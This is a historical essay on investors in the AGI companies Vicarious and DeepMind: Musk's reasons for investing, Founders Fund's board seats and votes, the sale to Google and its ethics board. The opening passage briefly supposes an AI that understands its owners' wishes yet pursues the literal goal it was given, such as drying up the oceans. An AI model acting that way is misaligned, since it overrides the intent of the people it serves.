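George thought the warnings were overblown. In *No, the robots are not about to rise up* (World Economic Forum, 2016), he imagined a robot that is told to dry up some spilled water and goes on to dry up the oceans. He argued that a robot clever enough to work out how to dry up the oceans would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why it shouldn't. He also expected human-level AI to arrive slowly, through many steps that researchers would share and celebrate in public. He thought that getting computers to behave with common sense was one of the problems researchers would have to solve before they could build it.

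But the Singularity Institute's argument does not depend on the robot misunderstanding anything, because a machine could know exactly what its owners would have wanted and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. In his essay, George assumes that a machine that knows what its owners want will also care about it, which is the point in dispute. He was also confident that progress would be public, yet his own company kept secret for four years how its best-known result worked.

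Phoenix was more excited about how powerful the technology would be. He says in Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* that human-level AI could help solve problems such as curing cancer and inventing fusion power "in hours or days". This makes George's reassurance harder to accept, because a system that could do decades of scientific work in a few days would leave people little time to notice that its goal was wrong.

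Early in 2015, a journalist asked Phoenix what time and resources Vicarious devoted to guarding against superintelligence. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), he wrote that the company "isn't doing anything about superintelligence". This was his summary, and he was openly scornful of the whole worry, but George's essay a year later gives little reason to doubt it.

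Yet both founders had just signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates it to 11 January. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) shows that Musk, Tallinn and Luke Nosek of Founders Fund also signed. The letter was mild enough for nearly everyone to sign, including LeCun, because it recommended more research without asking any company to slow down or change its plans. When George mentioned it in his essay, he picked out legal rules for self-driving cars and methods for verifying software. He and Phoenix could sign it sincerely without regarding superintelligence as a problem for them to solve, or as a problem at all.

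### From human-level AI to packing boxes

In 2015 Phoenix hoped that robots running Vicarious's software would clean up the Fukushima nuclear reactor, treat Ebola patients and build infrastructure on Mars. By 2017 the company planned robot arms to box up orders in warehouses or help prepare food. Phoenix told Axios that Vicarious was about to start field tests with customers, and that the $50 million from Khosla Ventures and others would be enough to turn its research into a commercial product. Sceptics pointed to the small number of papers and the years of secretive work without a product. Phoenix insisted that products had always been part of the plan.

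The first robot lines were running by March 2020, when Vicarious (2020) named the postal technology company Pitney Bowes and the cosmetics retailer Sephora as customers. Its robots packed dog toys and make-up, stacked boxes on pallets and assembled circuit boards. An ordinary industrial robot takes many years to pay for itself, which doesn't suit a manufacturer that changes its products every season. Vicarious installed the robots itself and charged by the number of parts they produced.

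The founders had not formally given up on AGI, though most of what they now offered customers was help with packaging. Their home page called AGI the "finish line" and set out a route from industrial robots through general-purpose robots to human-level AI.

In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, agreed to buy Vicarious. Intrinsic's *Mission momentum* announced that Phoenix would join Intrinsic with a team of engineers and business staff, while George and a smaller group would go to DeepMind. Researchers from the two AGI companies Founders Fund had backed ended up in the same laboratory. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in March that Intrinsic was moving back into Google.

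The American Bazaar reported that Intrinsic did not disclose what it paid, so it is impossible to say whether Moskovitz's investment earned anything for his foundation or whether Founders Fund got its money back.

### Why Vicarious fell behind DeepMind

Founders Fund and Musk backed both companies, but only DeepMind became a leader in AI. A shortage of money is unlikely to have held Vicarious back in its first few years, since it had raised about $70 million by the start of 2015. The choice of method probably mattered more. DeepMind built its Atari player with deep learning, which improved rapidly as computers got faster and data more plentiful, while Vicarious spent those years on an approach that few others took up. DeepMind also had Google's money and computers from 2014.

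Investing in an AGI company does not necessarily bring AGI closer. The investors paid for Vicarious to try its idea, but the idea did not make it a leader in the field. That counts in their favour when judging what their money did, but less so when judging their decision to invest, because nobody in 2012 could have been sure that an approach based on the neocortex would fail. If it had succeeded, Moskovitz and Thiel would have helped pay for human-level AI at a company where one of the two founders thought the danger was mostly hype.

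## Investing to keep watch

Musk said he had bought shares in Vicarious and DeepMind so that he could watch what they were doing. If that is true, he did not much mind whether either company succeeded. His explanation is harder to check than it seems, but it became the best known of the reasons these investors gave.

### The lunch at SpaceX

Over lunch with Hassabis at SpaceX in 2012, Musk explained why he wanted to reach Mars. According to Time, he thought a colony there might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats and, according to Metz and colleagues, warned that it could follow the colonists to Mars.

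Thiel remembers the conversation as more of a contest. In his account, from a New York Times interview excerpted in the blog New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), Hassabis says he is working on the most important project in the world, a superhuman AI. Musk says his own project is the most important because he is making humans an interplanetary species. Hassabis replies that "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk goes quiet.

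Musk falls silent in all three versions, but Hassabis gives a warning in two of them and something closer to a boast in Thiel's. The difference affects how to interpret the investment. Time says Musk wanted to monitor DeepMind. Metz and colleagues say he wanted to be "closer to the creation of this technology", which could also mean he hoped to take part.

Thiel added that Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point about Mars. This can't be literally true, because Musk made the same point on television in June 2014. When an interviewer suggested that people could escape hostile robots by going to Mars, he answered that "the AI will chase us there pretty quickly". Yet in 2017 he again described Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over*. He seems to have held both views for years.

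### What Musk said about his reasons

The television interview was on the business channel CNBC, on 17 June 2014. The presenters asked Musk about Vicarious, and he brought up DeepMind himself. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, quotes him saying of the two investments that "it's not from the standpoint of actually trying to make any investment return". He added, "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on." He thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome" and mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which the people who build the AI do not expect it to turn on them. When one of the presenters asked what anybody could do about such dangers, Musk said he didn't know.

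In 2017, Musk gave Maureen Dowd of Vanity Fair a more specific account than he gave CNBC. AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* quotes him as saying that the DeepMind stake gave him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", and that the rate was accelerating. He claimed to have learned how fast the field was moving, not that a particular system was unsafe.

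Both statements came after Google had bought DeepMind, when he could disclaim interest in the profit without giving any of it up. He is not known to have publicly given watching as his reason before the sale. The accounts in Time and by Metz and colleagues date from 2023. Other articles, such as one in Fortune in 2017, only repeat the CNBC quotation, so they are not additional evidence.

Musk's actions at the time give the story some support. BGR's *Elon Musk* reported after the CNBC interview that Vicarious was pretty much the only company he invested in apart from SpaceX, Tesla and the solar power firm SolarCity. The two exceptions to his rule against investing in companies he did not run were both trying to build AGI, which suggests he had a special interest in it. The timing also fits, since he invested in Vicarious about two months after Google bought DeepMind and he ceased to be a shareholder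 there. He still owned his Vicarious shares when he talked to CNBC, so he was not speaking about that company with hindsight.

But Musk had just made a large profit on one AGI company, and he may also have bought into another hoping to do it again. He had also tried to buy DeepMind outright in early 2014, which suggests that by then he wanted control. Worry about AI was probably a large part of why he invested in 2012. It is impossible to tell from his later statements how much of his motive was to monitor the company and how much was to be involved in something important.

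### Thiel and Nosek

None of the accounts of the DeepMind deal gives safety as a reason for Founders Fund's investment. Thiel had been giving to AI-risk work for longer than Musk, so he would seem more likely than Musk to invest for that reason.

Luke Nosek, who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, was the enthusiast at the fund. Mallaby described Nosek's part in the deal in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss. Nosek had championed the fund's investment in SpaceX, and by 2010 he was looking for the next Elon Musk. He was taken with Hassabis, and when the other partners balked at the company's London location, he offered to fly there for the board meetings. Thiel was interested but kept his distance.

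Thiel told Mallaby that founders with a mission tend to have one company in them, and that Hassabis's mission was to build AGI. Venture capitalists like this trait because such founders don't give up when things get hard. An investor mainly worried about AGI would have reason to hesitate, because such founders are also hard to stop.

Thiel's ideas about venture capital left little room for supervising start-ups. Ferriss read out a passage from Mallaby's book in which Thiel doubts that sitting on boards is a good use of partners' time and thinks start-ups should succeed or fail on their own. Thiel also rejected voting on investments, because he thought a fund that bought only what every partner could accept would end up with mediocre companies. A single partner with enough conviction could therefore commit the fund to an investment, and for DeepMind that partner was Nosek.

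The fund's enthusiasm cooled as the sums grew. Nosek promised Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the Series C, but it backed out at the last minute. It did still put some money into the round, according to Mallaby, so Thiel's loss of interest in late 2012 was not a complete stop. (It also means that the first cheque did not pay for the whole of the fund's final stake.)

This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from an investor who was there to keep watch. Watching a company becomes more useful as its technology starts to work, and DeepMind's was starting to work in 2013. The objections inside Founders Fund were about the price and the lack of a product. The fund did keep its shares, and an investor can keep watching without buying more. But nobody in these accounts argues that the fund should take part in the Series C to learn more about a dangerous technology.

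Thiel was still interested in AI risk. He spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post on LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. So he was still spending time with people who feared AGI after he no longer wanted to buy more of DeepMind, which suggests that he saw the investment as separate from his interest in AI risk.

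Thiel's view of technological progress is a better explanation. In about 2011 he argued in an essay called "The End of the Future" that progress had slowed almost everywhere except in computing. An investor who believed that would be drawn to an ambitious computing company even if he also thought it was dangerous. Thiel told the Times in 2025 that AI carried risks, but that "if all we have is A.I., I will take it". In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he blamed some of the stagnation on people who were frightened of where science was heading, and said his instinct was to push back. He gave these interviews about 15 years after the investment and may have changed his mind, but his comments fit how the fund behaved at the time.

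### What a shareholder can find out

Musk owned about 3 percent of DeepMind. British law entitles every shareholder, however small, to a copy of the company's annual accounts. Shareholders can also see the list of shareholders, the records of shareholder meetings and the directors' service contracts. They have no general right to read board minutes, the business plan or research results, and a private company does not have to hold an annual meeting where they could ask about these. The accounts arrive months after the year they cover. Musk could have seen from them roughly how much DeepMind was spending, but not that its software had learned to play Breakout.

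California law, which applied to Vicarious, gives shareholders more access to company records. They can demand to see the accounting records and the board's minutes if their purpose is reasonably related to their interests as shareholders. It is an open question whether concern about human extinction would qualify as such a purpose.

Information rights can fill some of these gaps, for instance by giving an investor monthly accounts and the annual budget. Some agreements also let an investor send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Companies tend to offer these terms to their larger investors. Standard American agreements let the company withhold trade secrets, which at an AI laboratory could easily include the research that would most interest a worried shareholder. Musk's agreement with DeepMind does not appear to be public, so it is unclear what information rights he had, if any.

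A director sees far more. He gets the board papers, can inspect the accounting records at any time, and can question the chief executive in person. In return, he must keep what he learns confidential and not use it for his own ends. A director appointed by a fund cannot even pass the papers to the fund unless the company has agreed. Nosek and Tallinn had this kind of access to DeepMind, though Tallinn had a different reason for investing. There is no sign that Musk had such access.

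Mallaby says Nosek came back from each DeepMind board meeting in London very excited, while the partners who had stayed in California remained sceptical. He does not mention Nosek ever coming back alarmed. A director hears about progress mainly from the people making it, who need his support for the next funding round. A board seat is therefore a good way to learn how fast the work is going, but it makes staying detached harder.

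The remaining way for an investor to keep watch is through friendship with the founders. Founders can tell an investor whatever they like over dinner, and Musk probably learned more about DeepMind this way than from any document. The best evidence comes from August 2015, after the sale, when he no longer had a stake in the company. Hassabis invited him to the first meeting of DeepMind's safety board, which Musk hosted at SpaceX, and he heard the company's plans there. Musk's shares may have helped him build the relationship, since a founder has good reason to make time for a famous investor. But such access depends on goodwill, and founders can withdraw it as soon as the investor becomes a nuisance.

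### What a watcher can do with bad news

Suppose that Musk had learned in 2013 that DeepMind was close to building something dangerous. He could have gone to the founders, but one of them, Hassabis, had alerted him to the danger in the first place. A private warning is useful mainly when the people in charge have missed something, but DeepMind's founders already knew about the risk and believed they could handle it.

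He could have voted against management, but 3 percent of the votes rarely decides anything. Selling his shares would have achieved even less, because DeepMind would have kept his $5 million and the next owner might have cared less about safety. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, since they have no public market and the company's rules often restrict who may buy them.

Musk used the option of going public most, although he spoke about AI in general and not about anything he had seen at DeepMind. In August 2014 he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", Chuck Bednar of the news site redOrbit recalled that November. Musk had just posted a comment on the website Edge saying that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast AI was advancing. He put the risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most.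 The comment disappeared within minutes, but Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* preserved the text.

In the comment, Musk cites his access as a credential but names no system and gives no result, so readers could only take his word for it. Investors bound by confidentiality will often have this problem, because they may be less free to speak the more they know. A vague warning from a rich man is also easy to dismiss, and Business Insider put "killer robots" in its headline.

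He was more right about the speed of AI progress than about the danger. Less than 18 months later, a DeepMind program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game that most researchers had expected computers to need another ten years to master. But both of his deadlines, November 2019 and November 2024, passed without an AI catastrophe. His stake may well have given him a better sense of the pace than outsiders had, but he could not have learned from DeepMind's results when fast progress would become dangerous.

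Musk also took his warning to President Obama, but little came of it. Testifying in 2026 in his lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Musk told the jury that when he gave the warning, "AI was not good enough to seem scary smart" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). It is hardest to get people to act on a warning when it comes early, before the danger is obvious.

Another possibility was to start a rival, as Musk did when he helped found OpenAI in 2015. Of the responses listed, only this one needs no agreement from anyone except the people who join. It also adds another developer to the field the investor was worried about.

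Information can also do harm when it reaches the wrong person. Time reports that a few weeks after the lunch at SpaceX, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page of Google. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography calls this bragging and says it may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, a purchase Musk later tried to prevent. Page had other reasons to be interested, including the demonstration of the Atari player, so Musk's part is uncertain.

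### Was it worth watching?

The best argument for buying a stake to keep watch is that outsiders had few other ways to learn what DeepMind was doing. The company was secretive in its early years and did not publish its first paper on the Atari system until December 2013, a month before the sale. Somebody who relied on published research would have been a year or more behind. Five million dollars was not much for Musk to pay for better information, and he could expect to get at least some of it back.

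What Musk saw as a shareholder may also have persuaded him to spend much of 2014 warning the public about AI risk, and later to give money to the Future of Life Institute. If so, that was a benefit of investing. Having invested in two AGI companies also made his warnings harder to dismiss as those of someone who had never met the people doing the work.

However, the shares may not have been what persuaded him. The conversation that left him speechless took place before he had invested. He might have learned just as much by staying in touch with Hassabis as a friend, or by paying for independent research into how fast AI was improving. Owning shares also makes an investor less credible when he says that AI is advancing at astonishing speed, because the claim promotes companies he has invested in. Musk still had a stake in Vicarious in June 2014.

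The main objection is that knowing about a danger is useful only if the investor can do something about it. Musk never said publicly what he would have to see at DeepMind before he acted, or what he would do then, and his "I don't know" on CNBC suggests that he had not worked it out. Meanwhile, his money was funding the research he wanted to monitor.

Watching can still be useful. Investors who learn of a problem early have time to look for allies or press for new rules, even if they have no power over the company. But they would do better to decide beforehand what they are looking for and to negotiate some right to act when they see it. The time to ask for that right is before investing, while the company still needs their money.

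Musk's more recent thinking goes some way towards this. In July 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Competitors have reasons to exaggerate each other's faults, or to go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. But they would review a model while its developer could still hold it back, and they could turn to the government if the developer refused.

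## Votes, board seats and the sale to Google

Founders Fund and Tallinn each got a seat on DeepMind's board at about the time they bought shares. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund became a director on 23 February 2011, two days before DeepMind issued a batch of new shares, and Tallinn became one on 23 December 2011, five days before another batch. Musk never had a seat, although he ended up with about three times as many shares as Tallinn's fund. So a seat depended on what an investor asked for before he paid and whom the founders wanted on the board, as well as on the size of his stake.

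### Who sat on the board

Going by the appointment dates in Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, DeepMind's founders held a board majority for only a little over half of the time the company was independent. Pulse, however, quotes a DeepMind spokesperson as saying that "the founders always held a board majority".

| Dates | Directors | Founders |
|---|---|---:|
| 7 December 2010 to 23 February 2011 | Hassabis | 1 of 1 |
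| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis, Nosek, David Gammon | 1 of 3 |
| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Nosek, Tallinn | 3 of 5 |
| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | The same five and Bart Swanson | 3 of 6 |

For ten months of 2011 Hassabis was the only founder on the board, so Nosek and Gammon could in principle have outvoted him. Legg and Suleyman joined on the same day as Tallinn, which gave the founders three votes out of five. When Swanson joined in June 2013, their share fell to half.

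The spokesperson's claim does not match a simple count of directors, so it needs some further explanation. It could still have been right in a legal sense, because a British company's constitution, its articles of association, can give some directors extra votes or let the chairman break a tie. DeepMind may also have been counting Gammon or Swanson as the founders' choice.

After 2011, Nosek and Tallinn could not outvote the founders if the founders voted together. Once Swanson had joined, the three investors could have tied a vote, and a tied motion normally fails. Tallinn's vote was probably more useful to the founders than to anyone who wanted to restrain them, since his support gave them four of the six votes. The board may never have divided this way. Start-up boards seldom settle disagreements by counting votes, because losing the directors' confidence is a more serious problem for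 a chief executive than losing a single motion.

### What Founders Fund's votes could block

Founders Fund's 27.4 percent stake was large enough to block a special resolution, which needs 75 percent of the shareholder vote. DeepMind had to pass such a resolution to change its articles of association or to sell new shares without first offering them to existing shareholders.

At the time of the sale, such a resolution would have failed by about 390,000 votes if the fund had voted no and every other shareholder had voted yes. The three founders, with 30.7 percent between them, could also have blocked one. Musk and Tallinn had about 4 percent and would have needed many more votes from other shareholders to do so.

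Founders Fund was close to losing this power. If DeepMind had sold another 1.6 million shares to others, the fund's stake would have dropped below a quarter. At the roughly $9.90 a share that Musk paid, selling them would have raised about $15 million, a small sum for a company trying to hire the best AI researchers in the world.

These calculations assume that every share carried one vote, and DeepMind's may not have. Venture investors usually have the articles of association rewritten when they buy in, to put their shares in a separate class with its own rights. Changing those rights normally takes the consent of three-quarters of the class, so a large investor can have a stronger veto than his percentage of the whole company would give him. Companies House recorded new articles for DeepMind in March 2011, soon after Nosek joined the board, and the company continued to file shareholder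 resolutions as it raised more money. Lead investors also tend to negotiate a private agreement listing decisions that need their approval. Founders Fund's veto could therefore have been wider than the one company law gave it, and was probably not much narrower.

None of this gave the fund a say in what DeepMind researched or how fast. The most it could have done for safety was to hold up a funding round until the founders agreed to some precaution. That would have been a serious threat to a company short of cash, but carrying it out would have damaged the fund's own investment. No account of DeepMind's early years mentions the fund making such a threat.

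### Could an investor have stopped the sale?

The buyer of a private company makes an offer for the shares, and each owner decides whether to sell. The shareholders do not have to pass a resolution. Google wanted to buy all of DeepMind, so in principle any owner could have refused to sell.

Under British law, a buyer who offers all shareholders the same terms and gets acceptances for 90 percent of the shares can compel the remaining owners to sell. Founders Fund held well over the 10 percent needed to prevent this, but Musk and Tallinn together held well under it.

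Most venture-backed companies have a drag-along clause in their articles, so they don't rely on the 90 percent rule. If the owners of some agreed proportion of the shares accept an offer, the clause forces everyone else to sell on the same terms. It is meant to stop one shareholder from blocking a deal that nearly all the others want. BVCA's *New Articles of Association*, a template from the trade body for British venture capital, includes one.

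Whether a drag-along clause could have forced Founders Fund to sell would have depended on the share of votes needed to trigger it. The other shareholders owned 72.6 percent of DeepMind, which would have been enough at a threshold of 70 percent but not at 75 percent. Some clauses also require the lead investor's consent. With or without a drag-along clause, Musk and Tallinn had no legal means of stopping the sale to Google unless they had negotiated some special right.

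Founders Fund may well have had the means to block the sale, but a fund manager would have found it very hard to justify turning down Google's offer because he distrusted Larry Page. The fund's shares were worth about $178 million at Google's price, and most of that belonged to its clients. Thiel had already concluded that DeepMind was too expensive at a fraction of that price.

The filings from that winter show no sign of obstruction. Companies House received shareholder resolutions from DeepMind on 16 December 2013, a change to its share rights on 19 December, and more resolutions on 23, 27 and 31 January 2014. The December changes may have had more to do with the shares DeepMind had issued on 2 December than with the sale to Google. Still, they went through, although a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can often block such changes.

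### Thiel and the move to California

Thiel's failed attempt to move DeepMind to Silicon Valley is the clearest case of a major investor asking the founders for something they did not want to give. He asked when he had the most leverage, before he had signed anything and while Hassabis had no other investor to turn to.

Thiel still had some power over DeepMind, because he could have refused to invest, and the company might then have started much later or not at all. But he wanted to own part of DeepMind more than he wanted it to be in California, and once Hassabis had worked that out, the threat to walk away gave Thiel little leverage. Nosek's offer to fly to London for board meetings also made the distance easier to accept.

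The fund's formal position improved for a while after it invested, because Nosek was one of only three directors for most of 2011. But a board vote to move the company would have achieved almost nothing if the researchers had preferred to stay in London. DeepMind's value lay almost entirely in people who could resign, since it had no factory or product to move. Pulse reports that Google and Facebook also wanted DeepMind to relocate to Silicon Valley, but it stayed in London after the sale.

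An investor who wanted more attention to safety would have had a harder time than Thiel did, because it is much harder for a part-time director to tell whether a company's researchers are being careful enough than to check which city the company is in. A vote also can't make researchers good at being careful.

### How Google came to DeepMind

Musk, one of the worried investors, told Page, then Google's chief executive, about DeepMind in 2012, which may have led to the sale. The two had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in their late-night conversations, and Page was dismissive.

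The dates are consistent with Musk having told Google about DeepMind. MrWeb reported, citing Forbes, that Google tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012, and Metz and colleagues say that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy it by the end of that year. But Google could also have learned of DeepMind that autumn, when the London start-up bid against Google, Microsoft and Baidu for Geoffrey Hinton and his students. A start-up bidding against such large companies would have attracted some attention. Hinton, who went to Google, also owned a few DeepMind shares by the time of the sale. Musk may have brought Google's interest forward by some months, but it is hard to believe that Page would otherwise have missed the company.

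If Musk did tip Page off, it was an odd result, since he had invested to keep an eye on a dangerous technology. He had good reason to discuss AI risk with Page, one of the most powerful people in the industry. But warning him that a company might soon build superhuman AI would probably also have made the company sound like an excellent purchase.

Page approached Hassabis himself in June 2013, according to Mallaby. DeepMind was raising money at the time. It appointed Swanson to the board on 11 June, issued new shares on 14 June, and issued more in December, when the talks with Google were well advanced. The new money helped Hassabis because a company about to run out of cash has to take whatever a buyer offers. Tallinn's fund invested in the Series C, so it helped fund the company while the founders bargained.

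Musk and Page fell out over AI at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley, though accounts differ on which one. Page argued that machines surpassing people would just be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favouring his own species. Isaacson dates this to 2013. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, put it in July 2015, a year and a half after the sale. The quarrel helps explain why Musk was so dismayed by the sale only if Isaacson's date is right, which would place it around the time Page approached Hassabis. The two men may have had the same argument more than once, and Isaacson's account of their earlier conversations suggests that Musk already knew Page did not share his fears.

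### Why Hassabis sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues say he decided he had no choice but to sell when the large technology companies began bidding for researchers.

Google could offer Hassabis computing power and an end to fundraising, which his investors could not. DeepMind's programs needed a great deal of computing power because they learned by trial and error, playing a game over and over until they got good at it. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis based his decision mainly on Google's credible promise to provide enough.

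DeepMind's later accounts suggest that he was right about the scale of the money required. The company lost £54.3 million in 2015, of which £44.3 million was staff costs, and it grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 in its first few years under Google. Founders Fund's first investment would have covered about nine days of that loss. An independent DeepMind would no doubt have spent less because it would have had less money, but it would also have been trying to keep its researchers while Google offered them several times their pay to leave.

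Facebook offered the founders more than Google did, which Metz and colleagues describe as a bigger payout to the founders rather than a higher price for the company. According to a summary on the website Podcast Mentions, which attributes the figure to a book by Cade Metz, the founders would have made about twice as much from Facebook. The three founders' shares were worth about $200 million at Google's price, so if the summary is accurate, they gave up about another $200 million between them.

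They had two reasons to turn it down. Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to their safety conditions, and Hassabis did not think Zuckerberg understood how important AI was. The LessWrong review says that when the two men talked, Zuckerberg did not seem to rate AI above virtual reality or 3D printing. Because there were two reasons, it is hard to say how much money the founders gave up for safety in particular. Hassabis might have chosen Google for its computers and for a patient boss who shared his excitement, even if Zuckerberg had agreed to every condition.

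### The bid by Musk and Nosek

Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and he and Nosek tried to raise the money to stop it. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour shut in an upstairs closet on a Skype call to Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, according to Isaacson.

The bid never reached DeepMind's board, according to Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023). This presumably means that nobody made a formal offer to the directors, since one of them, Nosek, already knew about the bid and was helping to organise it. That put him in an awkward position, because he owed DeepMind his independent judgement about which offer was better for it. British law would have required him to declare his interest to the other directors if the bid had got any further.

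Money was the main difficulty. A bid matching Google's $650 million would have required less than that in cash, because some of the owners were on Musk's side or might have been. If Founders Fund and Musk had kept their shares, the bidders would have needed about $450 million to buy the rest, or about $250 million if the founders had kept theirs too. But then the founders would have given up $200 million in cash and the fund's clients $178 million, and the new owners would still have had to pay for years of research. The LessWrong review points out that it looked doubtful that Musk could raise enough without Thiel's support.

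It is unclear whether DeepMind would have been safer with Musk as its owner. He took AI risk more seriously than Page did, but he was also running two other companies and was used to getting his way. The review says that sources conflict over which offer promised DeepMind more autonomy. Musk took the rejection badly. A year later he was still calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

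The bid also came very late. Nosek had promised that Founders Fund would lead the Series C in 2013, but his partners pulled out. Leading that round would have cost the fund far less than buying the company a few months later, and Hassabis would have been under less pressure to sell. The investment might only have delayed a sale, since DeepMind would have needed more money in a year or two. But if anyone at the fund wanted to keep DeepMind independent, they could have done so during the Series C at a price the fund could afford.

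### The sale

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. The Information reported a price of $550 million that month, but the most likely figure is about $650 million.

All six directors left the board on 24 January. An attorney at Google's headquarters in California, a company director based in Dublin and a London solicitor replaced them. Hassabis continued to run the laboratory and now leads all of Google's AI work, but from that day neither he nor the other founders had a seat on the company's board. Nosek, Tallinn and Musk were left with no formal connection to the company. Any protection could outlast the sale only if it was in the terms Google had agreed to.

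### Who asked for the safety conditions

Under the conditions of the sale, Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI that DeepMind built.

The investors may seem to have been behind the safety terms of the sale, since Tallinn was a director and had worried about AI for longer than almost anyone in business. Isaacson writes that Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member, which could suggest that Musk had pressed him for it.

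However, Metz and colleagues say that Hassabis and his co-founders insisted on both conditions, as does Mallaby. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book names Suleyman as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders on pressing Google for an ethics and safety board. It would have been particularly strange for Thiel to ask for the ban on military work, since he had co-founded Palantir, which sells software to the American armed forces and intelligence agencies.

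In Mallaby's account, which the Wall Street Journal excerpted in March 2026, the investors appear mainly as part of a bluff. The founders named their billionaire backers in the negotiations to suggest more support than they had. Suleyman says the backers "didn't really have our backs".

Musk and Nosek were trying to buy the company to keep it away from Google, so Suleyman's remark seems a little hard on them. But they offered a different owner with uncertain finances, not help in getting better terms from Google. The remark also fits what is known about Founders Fund, which had lost its enthusiasm a year earlier. Suleyman is not a neutral witness, though. He wanted the safety board more than anyone, and the story is more flattering to the founders if they won the board without help.

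### What the backers' names were worth

The investors seem to have contributed very little to the conditions directly. They did not propose the conditions, and Founders Fund is not known to have used its votes or shares to get them.

Founders Fund missed an opportunity here. Google wanted every share, and the fund owned more of them than anyone else. It could have refused to sign until the safety board had a written constitution, independent members and some power that a court would enforce. This would not have conflicted with the fund's duty to its clients so long as Google paid the same price. The demand would have carried some risk, because Google could have lost patience, and a drag-along clause might have made the fund's signature unnecessary. But Google had been trying to buy DeepMind for at least a year and was already prepared to accept the conditions in principle. Asking for stronger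 ones would have been a reasonable gamble for an investor who cared about them. Tallinn did care, but he owned too few shares for his signature to matter much.

Still, the founders were arguably better off for having chosen these investors. A threat to walk away only works if the buyer believes the seller can do without the deal. Most start-ups whose largest shareholder no longer wanted to buy more would have had trouble making that threat. DeepMind's shareholder list was public, and the company had filed an updated one in October 2013, during the negotiations. Anybody at Google who looked at it would have seen Thiel's fund at the top and Musk's trust further down, but not that Thiel had lost interest. Two ordinary venture funds with the same stakes would have made the bluff much less convincing.

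The investors were also unlikely to obstruct the founders. An ordinary venture capitalist on the board might have asked why they were complicating a $650 million sale with demands about ethics, or why they were turning Facebook down. Nosek and Tallinn understood why somebody might want an AGI company to have a safety board. Tallinn, whose vote could give the founders a majority, would probably have been glad to vote for one. This kind of help leaves little evidence, because it consists of not objecting. The investors may also have had little reason to object, if Facebook's extra money was going to the founders and not to all the shareholders.

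Hassabis may have had some of this in mind from the beginning. Hal Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, his history of the company, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit because he needed one minute with Thiel, and that he has never explained why he wanted Thiel. The simplest explanation is that Thiel was rich and one of the few people who might invest. If Hassabis expected to build something dangerous and to need powerful allies when he did, he could also have seen the advantage of a famous backer who already took the idea seriously.

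Facebook's offer probably helped the founders more than the bluff did. Google knew that a rival with plenty of cash wanted the same company, and it could win by agreeing to conditions that Zuckerberg had refused. That would have been true whoever owned the shares. The backers' names may also have helped a bit, but they stopped being useful on 24 January 2014, because by then Google owned the company and no longer had to wonder what Thiel or Musk might do if it broke its word.

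## The safety board after the sale

After the sale, the only protections left from the investors' time as owners were two conditions Google had accepted: a ban on military use and an independent board for AGI. By 2026 the board no longer existed and Google was supplying AI to the Pentagon.

### What the board could control

In the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, which summarises Hal Hodson's history of the company. If DeepMind ever created AGI, an Ethics Board would have sole control of it. DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members. Hodson's source thought the contract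 was far more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

Google conceded a lot for a buyer, but the board would gain control only once DeepMind had built AGI, and researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Somebody would have had to declare that DeepMind had built it, and Google would have had good reasons to deny it. Until then, the board would have had no control over a system, even one that was dangerous or useful to an army.

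It is also unclear who would have enforced the contract. The parties were DeepMind and Google, and after the sale Google owned DeepMind and chose its directors. If Google had broken the agreement, those directors would have had to sue Google. Google could also, in effect, have rewritten the contract on its own, since it controlled both companies. The founders may have had personal rights under the contract, but the text is not public. The former shareholders had been paid and would have struggled to show a court that they had lost anything.

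### The meeting at SpaceX

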